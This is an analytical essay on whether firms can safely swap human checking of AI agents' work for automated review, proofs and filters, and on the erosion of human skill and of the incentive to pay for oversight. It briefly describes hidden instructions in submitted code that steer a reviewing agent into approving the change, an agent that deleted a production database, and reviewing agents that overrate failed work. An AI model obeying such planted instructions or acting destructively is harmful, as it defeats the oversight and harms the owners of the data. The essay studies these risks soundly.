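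Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any proof not tied to a specification, but 11.5% of the programs it verified on one set of tasks, and 14.8% on another, failed hidden tests. In their example of how this can happen, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would then pass. The same model wrote the specifications and the programs, so the same misunderstanding could have affected both. This may not explain every failure, but an error rate that high matters in software that handles payments.

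A proof also depends on everything beneath the proved program. *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes a version of zlib that ten agents built and proved correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the program itself. They did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime software that Lean programs rely on. Engineers can extend proofs to cover more of the software. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers a whole compiled program running on Linux, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Human experts guided the AI models used in that work.

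### The argument for ending human code review

Many errors break no written rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that violate only implicit rules about how a program should behave. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Finding them requires understanding what the program is for, which another AI system could do.

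Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, goes further and argues that agents should replace people as the reviewers of most code. The argument has three premises:

1. Agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost. These purposes are finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of how the program is changing.
2. Having people review code that agents write is a dead end. Reviewers can't see subtle errors in plausible code, so they approve what looks right, and the queue grows as agents write more.
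3. Human review now costs more than it is worth. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, while fewer and fewer defects escape the agents but not the people.

Monperrus concludes that an agent's approval should be enough for most code changes. People would still review high-risk changes, new designs, code for which a named person is legally accountable, and cases where an agent is uncertain.

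The evidence for the second premise is good. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment repaired only 39% of silent defects, and the number of pull requests is growing far faster than the number of programmers. But this doesn't show that agents review well. For the first premise, Monperrus cites studies in which AI comments matched those of trained reviewers, and notes that agents have solved more than 80% of a well-known set of programming problems, though solving a problem is different from noticing that somebody else's solution is wrong. Monperrus gives no separate argument that agents keep a team aware of changes, and accepts that firms may lose the informal conversations through which knowledge spreads.

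The third premise depends on how many of the errors that agents approve would have been caught by a person, and nobody supplies that number. The plan to bring in people when an agent is uncertain also relies on agents detecting when they may be wrong, and the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were poor at that. Monperrus suggests training reviewing agents to report uncertainty and requiring several independent ones to agree.

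Reviewing agents also have a weakness that human reviewers don't share, because whoever proposes a change can hide instructions in the code that tell the agent to approve it. Monperrus acknowledges that no complete defence exists. A firm that accepts code from outsiders therefore has more reason to keep a human reviewer than one whose agents work only on its own instructions.

### AI reviewers on real changes

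Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 pull requests from public projects that used coding agents. They compared the outcomes of 2,456 that had received comments but no formal approval or rejection.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Abandoned | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
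| Mostly people | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| People and AI equally | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% |
| Mostly AI | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Only AI | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |

Projects merged far fewer of the changes that only AI had reviewed. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI should assist human reviewers, not replace them. But the gap may exist simply because projects had no interest in some of those changes, so nobody commented on them or merged them, whatever the AI reviewer wrote. The merge rate also doesn't measure whether either kind of reviewer found the errors.

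The study's evidence on the comments themselves is more relevant to human work. It counted a comment as "signal" if it raised an important issue, such as a crash, a security flaw or a performance problem. Only AI had reviewed 98 of the abandoned changes, and in 60.2% of these, at most 30% of the comments were signal. Of the 13 tools, 12 averaged below 60% signal. The count relied on keywords and covered only abandoned changes, so it can't show that noise caused the abandonment. But the study also cites earlier research in which developers acted on 60% of human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from AI tools. If one comment in five is useful and each takes two minutes to assess, a developer spends ten minutes assessing comments for every useful one.

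Newer models can be much more precise, at least when they look for security flaws. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview search 281 open-source projects, and it reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. This figure does not measure how many vulnerabilities the model missed.

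The search also created a lot of work. By 22 May 2026, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and completed 97 fixes, while nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119 candidates. At an hour each, reviewing them would take one person about 12 working years. Anthropic attributed the backlog to a shortage of people to check the findings. Part of this load is temporary, because the projects had accumulated bugs for years and each bug needs fixing only once. A firm that adds a good AI reviewer will probably still need more people for correction at first.

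Agents don't reliably correct the problems they find, either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs. Something flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response removed the error.

### Errors that worker and checker share

A firm whose AI checker misses 10% of errors on a standard test can expect the same rate on its agents' work only if the agents' errors are no harder for the checker to catch than those in the test. A checker built on the same model as the agents, or trained on similar data, may make the same mistakes and so fail to catch them.

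Suppose agents produce 10,000 items and make errors in 2% of them, or 200. If the checker misses 10% of errors regardless of their kind, 20 get through. If half the errors fall in a blind spot that the agent and checker share, 100 get through even when the checker catches all the others. The last row of the table assumes a person who recognises 70% of errors.

| | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
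|---|---|---|
| Errors the checker misses | 20 | 100 |
| Share of all items that go out wrong | 0.2% | 1% |
| Errors left after a second such checker | 2 | 100 |
| Errors a person would find in the approved items | 14 | 70 |

If a second checker catches nine tenths of errors, it will remove nine tenths of those the first checker missed when the two err independently, but none when they share the same blind spots. Monperrus's proposal to require agreement among several agents therefore helps only to the extent that the agents have different blind spots. Using models from different companies probably helps, but Chowdhury and colleagues note that AI tools often review code written by models from the same provider.

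Human review would also find five times as many errors if the agent and checker share a blind spot as it would if their misses are independent, yet the checker's score on a standard test would be the same in both cases. Spending six minutes on each approved item would take a person about 1,000 hours. A firm could find out which case it is in by having people check 1,000 of the approved items, which would take about 100 hours. They would find an average of seven errors if there is a shared blind spot, and one or two if the misses are independent. Planted errors are less useful for this test because they may not resemble the errors the agents make.

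The results of Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a miss rate of 50% is not too pessimistic when both agents use the same model. Their reviewing agents rated most failed attempts as likely successes. When told to look for bugs, they still rated nearly half that way. The tasks were hard, so the rates should be lower in routine work. The figures also don't separate shared blind spots from errors that any reviewer would find difficult. To separate them, researchers would have to give the same failures to reviewers built on different models and count the failures that every reviewer missed.

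A reviewer that sees the working agent's whole history may adopt the agent's mistaken assumptions, which would make it less independent than one that sees only the result and its own evidence. Firms could test this cheaply by giving the same work to reviewers with and without the history.

### How a filter sets the human workload

A filter saves human time when it can tell which work is likely to be wrong. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

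(share accepted × accuracy of accepted work) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to compare 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident it was. The filter accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on one set of cases and tested it on others. To pass, a system had to be reliable enough that chance was unlikely to explain the result.

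GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the audits correctly by itself, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Since their accuracy was almost equal, the most likely explanation is that Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its errors. A hospital with 1,000 audits a day and 15 minutes per review would need three more full-time clinicians (24 hours of work a day) if it chose GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy.

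The shares of cases sent for review depend on the reviewers' accuracy, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed instead of measuring. If the accepted answers are right 75% of the time and the firm wants 80% overall, reviewers who get 90% of their cases right need to see a third of all cases, while reviewers who get 80% right need to see every case. Reviewers may well do worse on filtered cases, because the filter sends them the hard ones and a long run of these is tiring. A target of 76% also still allows almost a quarter of the audits to be wrong.

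A single AI system can also need far more review on some questions than on others. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) tested a system that reads police reports of road crashes and flags features such as an animal on the road or a car going the wrong way. To ensure that 90% of the flags were right, people had to review 72.2% of the flags for wrong-way driving, but none for six of the 16 features. A firm that set one review rate for the whole system would waste time on some questions and miss errors on others. The 90% target covers only the crashes that the system flagged. Finding the ones it missed would take further human work, such as checking a random sample.

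### Which work can do without human checkers

Automated checks are most able to fill the oversight gap when software has a precise standard to meet, such as a rewrite that must match the original or a library that must never crash. Tests and proofs can then replace nearly all human code reading, while a few experts choose which properties to check and examine what the proofs leave out. Such projects were a small part of software work two years ago, and cheaper proofs are likely to make that part larger.

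AI reviewers can probably take over the first reading of routine changes to well-tested code. Whether people can stop reading most of those changes depends on how often the AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code, so a firm should have people check a sample of approved changes before it cuts its human reviewers. The case for human checking is stronger for new features, because no test or proof can establish what the customer wanted, and a second agent working from the same instructions may misread them in the same way.

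In claims handling, whether staff can keep up with the checking depends on how good the filter is. At the insurance office, software can easily check for signatures and confirm that sums add up, but the medical reasoning needs judgement. The 13 remaining staff have 104 hours a day between them and spend about 33 on claims that agents pass up, which leaves 71 for checking. If the filter sent them the same share of the 2,000 claims as Sonnet 5 needed in the clinical audits, six-minute checks would take 59 hours. With GPT-5.4's share, the checks would take 78 hours, seven more than they have. If the office doubled its output to 4,000 claims, the staff would not have enough time with either filter.

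## Whether firms keep people skilled enough to correct agents

Finding an agent's mistake is of little use unless somebody can correct it, and most people who can learned how by doing the work themselves. Agents now do much of that work. The fifth premise of the argument that firms will cut too far is that they do not renew the skill to correct agents. Bainbridge wrote in a 1983 paper, quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), that former manual operators were monitoring the systems of the day, and that these systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

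### A stock that drains slowly

A firm's stock of skill grows through training and shrinks through retirement and disuse. Suppose a software company has 100 engineers who can find and repair errors in agents' code. Each does this for 20 years and their ages are evenly spread, so five retire every year. The company hires five trainees a year to replace them, and each trains for five years. Just after hiring this year's five, when it has 25 people in training, the company stops hiring because agents can do the trainees' work.

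| Years after hiring stops | Reviewers if hiring never resumes | The same reviewers' capacity if each loses 3% of their skill a year | Reviewers if the company hires ten trainees a year from year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| 8 | 85 | 67 | 85 |
| 12 | 65 | 45 | 65 |
| 15 | 50 | 32 | 80 |
| 19 | 30 | 17 | 100 |

For five years after the company stops hiring trainees, those it hired earlier replace everyone who retires. It still has 100 reviewers at the end of that time and has saved 50 person-years of trainees' pay, so the decision looks like a success. If managers resume hiring in year 8, when the company is 15 reviewers short, the number of reviewers keeps falling until year 12 because new trainees need five years of training. Even if the company hires twice as many trainees each year as it used to, it does not get back to 100 reviewers until year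 19. In the worst year, 65 reviewers have to teach 50 trainees, whereas 100 used to teach 25.

Disuse takes effect earlier. The 3% rate is only an illustration, but any positive rate of skill loss reduces capacity from the first year, even though the number of reviewers stays the same.

A firm can shorten the delay by hiring experienced people from elsewhere, as Ford did with its veteran engineers. That works for one firm, but not if most firms in an industry stop training at the same time.

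Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate how large a reserve of checking skill a firm needs to cover the delay in training. If a firm loses 10% of its skill each period and new training takes four periods to take effect, three periods of loss leave it with 0.9³, or 73%, of its original skill before the training helps. It must therefore start with 1.37 times the skill it needs. At those rates, an insurance office that always needs 13 skilled people would have to keep 18.

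Firms can also refill some roles faster than others. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. Its list of reviewers more than doubled, partly because of a new reciprocal reviewing rule. But the number of area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 31.9%.

### Learning beside an expert

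A firm that keeps hiring juniors can still lose skill, because what juniors learn depends on whom they learn from. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which the valuable knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot fully write it down. One example is an investment banker's sense of which anomaly in a financial model matters. In the model, novices acquire such knowledge only by working beside an expert, and each becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.

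Each expert runs one project, in which machines do some of the routine tasks and *n* novices do the rest. Since *n* is greater than one, the best experts pass their skill to more than one successor each, and the least skilled experts drop out. This is the only source of growth in the model.

Suppose machines then take over a further amount Δ of the novices' work on each project. After *t* generations, output with the new automation, divided by output without it, is

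*M*<sup>Δ</sup> × (1 − Δ/*n*)<sup>−(1−*θ*)</sup> × (1 − Δ/*n*)<sup>*θt*</sup>

Here *M* is the machines' productivity relative to a novice's, and *θ*, between 0 and 1, is higher where exceptional experts are more common. The first factor is the gain from replacing novices with more productive machines. The second is also a gain, because the displaced novices let less skilled experts run their own projects. The third starts at one and shrinks with every generation, because fewer novices learn from the best experts.

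With the values in Ide's illustration (*M* = 2, *n* = 1.7, Δ = 0.5 and *θ* = 0.5), output is immediately 68% higher than it would have been without the automation. The gain falls to 41% after one generation and 19% after two. Output is slightly lower than it would have been after three generations, and 16% lower after four. Ide's discount factor suggests that generations are ten years apart, so the gain would last about three decades.

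All the novices still have jobs in this example. Automation raises output now if machines outperform novices, and it lowers later growth if the best experts end up with fewer novices. Experts could still train as many novices as before if automation also saved them time and let them run more projects. In the example, they would have to run at least 42% more.

Novices would pay to work beside a top expert, but they have no savings, cannot borrow against future earnings, and cannot accept a wage below zero. Top experts therefore ignore part of the value of the novice positions they cut. Ide proves that cutting these positions through automation reduces total welfare if people give enough weight to the future.

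The model covers a whole economy's output, and its machines do not improve after the initial change, so it can't predict when any firm will run short of reviewers. But it does show a loss that a count of juniors would miss. Some evidence supports its assumption about how people learn. Ide cites Emanuel and colleagues' study of a large US company, in which younger engineers got more feedback when they sat with experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code.

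### How trainees pay for their training

Firms have long hesitated to pay for training in general skills, because a trained employee can take them to a competitor. Firms usually solve this by paying trainees less than the value of what they produce, an arrangement Luis Rayo describes in Kellogg Insight (2026). According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's review of contracts. If an agent does that review cheaply, the firm loses the income that paid for the associate's training.

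Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when apprenticeship survives AI. Their answer depends on the ratio between the value of a fully trained person working with AI and the value of what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above Euler's number, about 2.72, taking on apprentices is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below that, there is no such guarantee. Training gets shorter because the expert has less knowledge left to sell, and further progress in AI may end apprenticeship altogether. According to the abstract of a later version, the ratio uses the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI instead of AI's own output, but the threshold is the same.

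Suppose a trained lawyer produces work worth $300,000 a year and an agent produces work worth $100,000. The ratio of the two is 3, so training is safe. If the agent's output rises to $150,000, the ratio falls to 2 and training is at risk, unless better tools also raise the lawyer's output to $450,000, which brings the ratio back to 3. Training therefore stays safe if AI raises the value of the lawyer's work by at least the same percentage as the agent's.

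Poaching can also reward a firm that trains nobody. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models two identical firms that decide how far to involve their workers in tasks an AI could do better alone. Involving them lowers output today but builds skill for when the AI fails. In one numerical example, one firm involves its workers fully, while the other leaves everything to the AI and draws on the people the first has trained. The second earns 3.6% more per worker. But workers in the model also prefer jobs that build their skills. Where firms cannot compete on pay, that preference can lead them to invest more in training, mostly in workers already nearly as good as the AI.

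### Whether firms are hiring fewer juniors

Two large studies suggest that firms are employing fewer early-career workers in the work most exposed to AI. One, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, used payroll records to compare occupations. According to Ide, it found that early-career employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other occupations, with no matching fall in senior jobs. Xu and colleagues, writing three months before Ide, gave the figure as 13%, so the 16% probably comes from a later version of the study.

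Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. Xu and colleagues report the pair's estimate as a 9–10% fall in junior employment within six quarters, with almost no change in senior employment. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

A 10% fall in the number of trainees implies a much larger percentage cut in hiring. The software company above would normally hire 7.5 trainees in six quarters. To lose 10% of its trainees, or 2.5 people, in that time through lower hiring alone, it would have to cut hiring by a third. If the cut lasted, the company would eventually have 67 reviewers instead of 100, though the number would not start to fall until the sixth year.

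Firms may have hired fewer juniors for reasons other than AI. US interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Software jobs are highly exposed to both of these as well as to AI. According to Ide, both estimates hold up when the researchers account for several such trends. Xu and colleagues add that the falls were concentrated where AI does tasks itself and were much smaller where it assists people, a difference that interest rates alone would not easily explain. Overhiring is harder to rule out, because the firms that adopted AI early may also have been the ones that overhired.

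Other studies have found different results. Ide cites one by Johnston and Makridis that found gains in employment and pay for younger workers, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues think its data may be too coarse. In Brazil, de Souza found that AI displaced young people in administrative jobs but helped them in production. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found widespread use of chatbots and little effect on earnings.

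A decline in junior jobs at firms that adopt AI does not necessarily mean that fewer people learn the work. Ide mentions anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Nobody has yet tracked where the people who would have taken those jobs went, or how good their new mentors are.

### What happens to skill when AI does the work

The most direct evidence on experienced staff comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied several hospitals that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the hospitals introduced AI to 22.4% afterward.

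The study measures how well people do without a system they have grown used to, which is close to what a firm needs to know about its reviewers. But it was observational and, as Gan and Gan point out, can't separate a loss of skill from a change in effort or in the kind of patients examined without AI. A doctor used to the AI's prompts may look less carefully without them. Researchers could tell skill from effort by testing the same doctors on the same recorded examinations before and after they start using AI, with a reward for accuracy.

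Learners risk never acquiring the skill at all. In a trial for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without AI help. According to Singh and colleagues, those who relied on AI were hardly any faster on average, and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code by themselves. Reviewers of agents' code need both skills. However, the trial tested how people learn one library, so it is limited evidence of what happens over years in a job. Results also varied with how people used the AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among high-school students. Students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but once they lost it, they scored below classmates who had never had one.

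Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Gan and Gan cite a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. In another simulator study, pilots who relied on automation retained the physical skills of manual flight better than the thinking skills it requires. That is a bad sign for overseeing agents, because the job depends almost entirely on thinking skills.

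A firm may not notice by itself that its staff have lost a skill. UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) describes an accounting firm that had used software for years to track the value of fixed assets. The firm discovered that its accountants had lost this skill only after a client found errors in reports they had prepared by hand. It had to pay the software's supplier to correct the errors. The software followed fixed rules and did not use AI.

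Economists have a simple equation for this kind of decline. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) takes it from a model by Caosun and Aral:

d*S*/d*t* = *κ*[*S*<sub>max</sub>(1 − *u*) − *S*]

where *S* is a worker's skill, *S*<sub>max</sub> is the level full practice would lead to, *u* is the share of the work given to AI and *κ* is the speed of learning and forgetting. In the long run, skill settles at *S*<sub>max</sub>(1 − *u*). If a fully skilled worker hands over 60% of the work and *κ* is 0.2 a year, skill falls to 73% of its original level after three years and 48% after ten, on its way to 40%.

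A manager who looks only a few years ahead has little reason to keep staff skilled enough to correct agents. *The Capability Transfer* uses a discount rate of 33% a year to represent a three-year horizon, so a loss ten years away counts for about 4% of its size. The same loss counts for 37% at the 10% rate the paper uses for a worker.

### Why good AI makes practice look wasteful

Siderius, Shumsky and Taylor (2026) model a firm whose workers slowly lose their expertise if they don't make the effort to check an AI system's output. Two of them explain the model in the Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*. Workers check an obviously bad system and don't need to check a perfect one. The problem arises when the system is usually right and workers bear only part of the consequences of its errors.

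Suppose checking an item takes effort that a worker values at $2 and always corrects any error, and the worker gets a bonus only if the item is right. If the AI gets one item in five wrong, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 20 percentage points, so a $10 bonus is enough to motivate it. If the AI gets one in fifty wrong, the bonus has to be $100. The firm would then pay $100 an item to prevent errors in 2% of items, which makes sense only if each error costs it more than $5,000. At the higher error rate, the threshold is $50. Planting known errors would make vigilance cheaper to reward, but workers would still be harder to motivate as the AI improved. In the Siderius model, an improvement in the AI can even reduce the firm's profit for this reason.

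The model's result depends on the type of work. In simple, low-value jobs such as call centres, firms may run the AI with little oversight. In complex jobs, people lose skill faster, and firms tend to have either mostly non-experts who rely on the AI or highly skilled experts who stay fully involved. Making skills easier to relearn can backfire, because people put less effort into checking if they think they can catch up later. The model describes what a profit-seeking firm would do, so it does not by itself show that firms invest too little.

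Gan and Gan reach a similar conclusion about automated checkers. In their model, human skill adds less when the checker is good, so a firm with a better checker spends less on maintaining its staff's skill. In their example, the most informative checker raises error detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works, but the firm's staff then do no routine practice. When the checker first fails, they find 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at a firm with the least informative checker. The first firm's staff can raise their rate to 50.6% by accepting false alarms on 20% of good work instead of 5%.

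The firm with the better checker would miss fewer errors overall unless the checker was out of action more than about 19% of the time, even if detection stayed at its initial low throughout every failure. Staff also retrain once a failure starts, which narrows the gap to six percentage points within ten periods. The danger is greatest where one period of bad detection can do irreparable damage, or where the checker fails unnoticed and retraining does not begin.

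### Other ways to keep people skilled

Firms can preserve a skill without preserving the job in which people used to learn it. Catalini and colleagues expect AI-driven simulations to shorten the time it takes to master a skill. Medical education research cited by Gan and Gan offers some support. It found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training did.

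The errors that firms have already found in their agents' work are good material for such exercises. A reviewer who checks 80 outputs a day, with an error rate of 2%, needs about 62 working days to come across 100 errors. Working through the same 100 errors in a simulator would take ten hours at six minutes each, and the trainee would learn the right answer every time. But a collection of past errors leaves out those that nobody caught, which are the hardest to learn to spot.

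Reviewing real work may also teach people something. Caosun and Aral assume in their equation that it doesn't, which is probably too pessimistic. Shumsky says that engineers who ask an AI to explain its reasoning tend to learn more than those who copy its answers. But reviewers seldom find out what they missed, so they get much less feedback than someone whose own code breaks. The beginners also did poorly in the experiment on silent defects, which suggests that reviewing requires some skill from the start.

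Aviation and nuclear power have rules that require staff to keep practising. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must do 40 supervised hours before they resume. Such rules help only if someone measures the practice that matters. The US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, but in 2016 government auditors found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often they did.

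A similar rule would be feasible in an office. If each of the 13 people left in the insurance office spent 56 hours a quarter deciding claims without an agent, this practice would take about 11 of their 104 staff hours each day and settle about 30 claims. After the 33 hours they spend on claims that agents refer to them, they would have 60 hours left, just enough for the 59 hours of checks that the better AI filter would send them. According to Singh and colleagues, some institutions use lighter measures, such as having staff commit to a judgement before they see the AI's, and Shell requires employees early in their careers to frame a problem before they use AI.

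Better agents will make some skills unnecessary. Few programmers can still write machine code by hand, and software is no worse for it, because compilers rarely make mistakes. The same could happen to routine coding or claims processing if agents become reliable enough. Taylor replies that firms then give AI harder problems, on which it is again unreliable. If so, the skill worth keeping is the skill needed for the hardest work a firm gives to agents, and people usually develop it by doing easier tasks first.

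### A loss that would not show yet

The premise's first claim, that people lose or fail to acquire skills they don't practise, is well supported, although no study has followed reviewers of agents' work long enough to show how fast this happens to them. The second claim, that firms will not replace the lost practice, is much less certain. In the models, firms have reasons to neglect it, and the fall in junior hiring suggests that some are doing so, but aviation and nuclear power firms have kept their staff practising for decades under regulation.

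Junior hiring in exposed occupations weakened after 2022. If training takes five years, the number of experienced reviewers would not start to fall until about 2028, so senior employment would be steady today whether or not a shortage was coming. A firm could find out sooner whether it faces a shortage by having its staff do a sample of work without agents every few months and recording how many errors they find.

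The premise is most convincing for work that takes years to learn and in which mistakes are noticed late, such as designing large software systems or judging the medical reasoning behind a claim. It is weak for a call centre that can train someone in a few weeks, because the firm can rebuild lapsed skills nearly as fast as it discovers the problem.

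## Whether firms have reason to pay for enough oversight

A firm can usually get skilled reviewers if it pays to train them, hire them or keep them in practice. The sixth premise of the argument that firms will cut too far is that they lack a reason to pay. Whether a firm has one depends mostly on how much of the harm from an error the firm itself bears.

### When a check pays for itself

Let *e* be the share of agents' outputs that are wrong and *d* the chance that a check detects an error. An undetected error costs everybody together *L* dollars, and a share *f* of that loss falls on the firm. If a check costs *c*, the firm gains from making it when

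*d* × *e* × *f* × *L* > *c*

For society as a whole, the check is worth making when *d* × *e* × *L* is greater than *c*. The table assumes that a six-minute check costs $5 in wages and finds 70% of errors, and that an ordinary error costs $500.

| Case | What a check saves everybody | What it saves the firm | Is it worth $5 to society? | Is it worth $5 to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of outputs wrong, firm bears the whole loss | $7.00 | $7.00 | Yes | Yes |
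| 2% wrong, firm bears half | $7.00 | $3.50 | Yes | No |
| 0.5% wrong, firm bears half | $1.75 | $0.88 | No | No |
| 0.5% wrong, firm bears half, but one error in 1,000 costs $1 million and the firm can pay only $200,000 of that | $5.25 | $1.57 | Yes | No |

Suppose the insurance office with 2,000 claims a day is in the second row. Checking every claim would cost $10,000 a day and prevent $14,000 of losses, $7,000 of which the firm would have borne. Not checking therefore leaves the firm $3,000 a day better off and other people $7,000 a day worse off. With these values, the firm would check only if it bore at least 71% of the loss.

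In the third row, a firm that checked everything would spend $5 to prevent $1.75 of harm. A firm whose agents have become very reliable may therefore be right to check much less.

Choosing more carefully which claims to check can remove the conflict in the second row. If a filter puts four fifths of the errors into 40% of the claims, 4% of those claims are wrong. Checking one of them saves everybody $14 and the firm $7, so the firm has reason to spend $5 on the check. About 0.7% of the other claims are wrong, and checking one of those isn't worth $5 to anyone.

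Lost skill, by contrast, makes a check less valuable. If reviewers caught only 39% of errors, as the programmers in the experiment on silent defects did, a check in the second row would save everybody $3.90. A firm that lets its reviewers' skill decline can therefore be right that checking is no longer worth the cost.

### Rare errors with very large losses

The last row of the table differs from the third only in that one error in 1,000 is a disaster, such as an agent sending a file of medical records to the wrong person. This triples the average loss from an error, to about $1,500, and makes checking worthwhile for society.

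The firm may not know that it is in the last row. At 2,000 claims a day and an error rate of 0.5%, the office makes about 200 errors in a month of 20 working days. The chance that none of them is the disaster is 82%. A manager who estimated *L* from the records of a month without the disaster would get $500 and stop checking.

Even a manager who knew the odds might pay for too little oversight, because a firm can't lose more than it has. The firm in the example can pay at most $200,000 of the $1 million loss. The other $800,000 falls on the victims, so that part of the loss gives the firm no reason to be careful.

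Checking every output is often a poor way to prevent disasters, though. If the firm knows which actions can cause them, it can have people approve only those actions, or add a delay that makes the actions reversible. Railway added such a delay after an agent deleted PocketOS's database. A delay lowers *L* for every error of that kind, including those a reviewer would have missed.

### The cost of keeping reviewers alert

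A check costs $5 only if the reviewer paid for six minutes of checking actually does it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, found that the pay needed to ensure consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

A firm usually can't see how hard a reviewer is thinking, so it rewards correct results. As the AI gets better, those results depend less on the reviewer's effort.

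Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. When a firm pays for each correct output, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*e*. Suppose catching a share *q* of errors costs the reviewer effort worth $5*q*² an item, or $2.45 for 70%. A reviewer who gets a bonus *R* for each correct output will increase *q* until a little more effort costs as much as it earns:

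10*q* = *eR*

Raising *q* to 0.7 requires a bonus of $350 an item at an error rate of 2%, and $1,400 at 0.5%. Cleverer schemes, such as paying for accuracy on a random sample or for agreement with colleagues, have the same problem. Yin and colleagues show that under any rule based only on accuracy, the necessary pay grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, though it may grow more slowly than under the simple bonus.

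No insurer would pay $350 to have a claim checked. According to Knowledge at Wharton, managers may instead rely entirely on the AI and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

A firm that must pay reviewers a bonus to motivate them has a reason to check too little, even if it bears the entire loss. The bonus transfers money from the firm to the reviewer, so a check costs society only the reviewer's time and effort. A check can therefore be worth making for society but too expensive for the firm to motivate.

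The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that a firm cannot see a reviewer's effort at all, though in practice it can at least record how long the reviewer had a document open. The second, which is realistic for most employees, is that pay can't fall below zero, so the firm can't fine a reviewer for missing an error.

Yin and colleagues also propose planting known errors and paying reviewers to catch them. In the example, a firm that planted an error in 5% of items and paid $140 for each one caught would get the same 70% detection for an average of $4.90 an item, however rare the AI's own errors were. This works only if reviewers can't tell the planted errors from real ones. The payments also only encourage reviewers to try harder, and lack of effort is not always the problem. "People just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks," Patrick Hall of George Washington University said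 in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, about banks that adopt agents.

A firm can also give people fewer boring tasks. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction from an AI. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction as well added almost nothing. The policy needs an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which was not true of the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested.

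### Losses that managers do not see

Firms also underestimate what checking saves them. Suppose an office learns of errors only when customers complain, and customers notice one in four. It will record an error rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 2%. The manager will conclude that a check prevents $1.75 of losses when it prevents $7. Once the office ends the checks, it has no other way to learn of errors, so nothing in its records will correct the mistake.

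Delay has a similar effect. If the firm bears the whole $500 but only after five years, a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year treats it as $310. A check is then worth $4.35, so the firm skips it. At a discount rate of 3%, which might suit a government better, the check is worth $6.04 and should go ahead.

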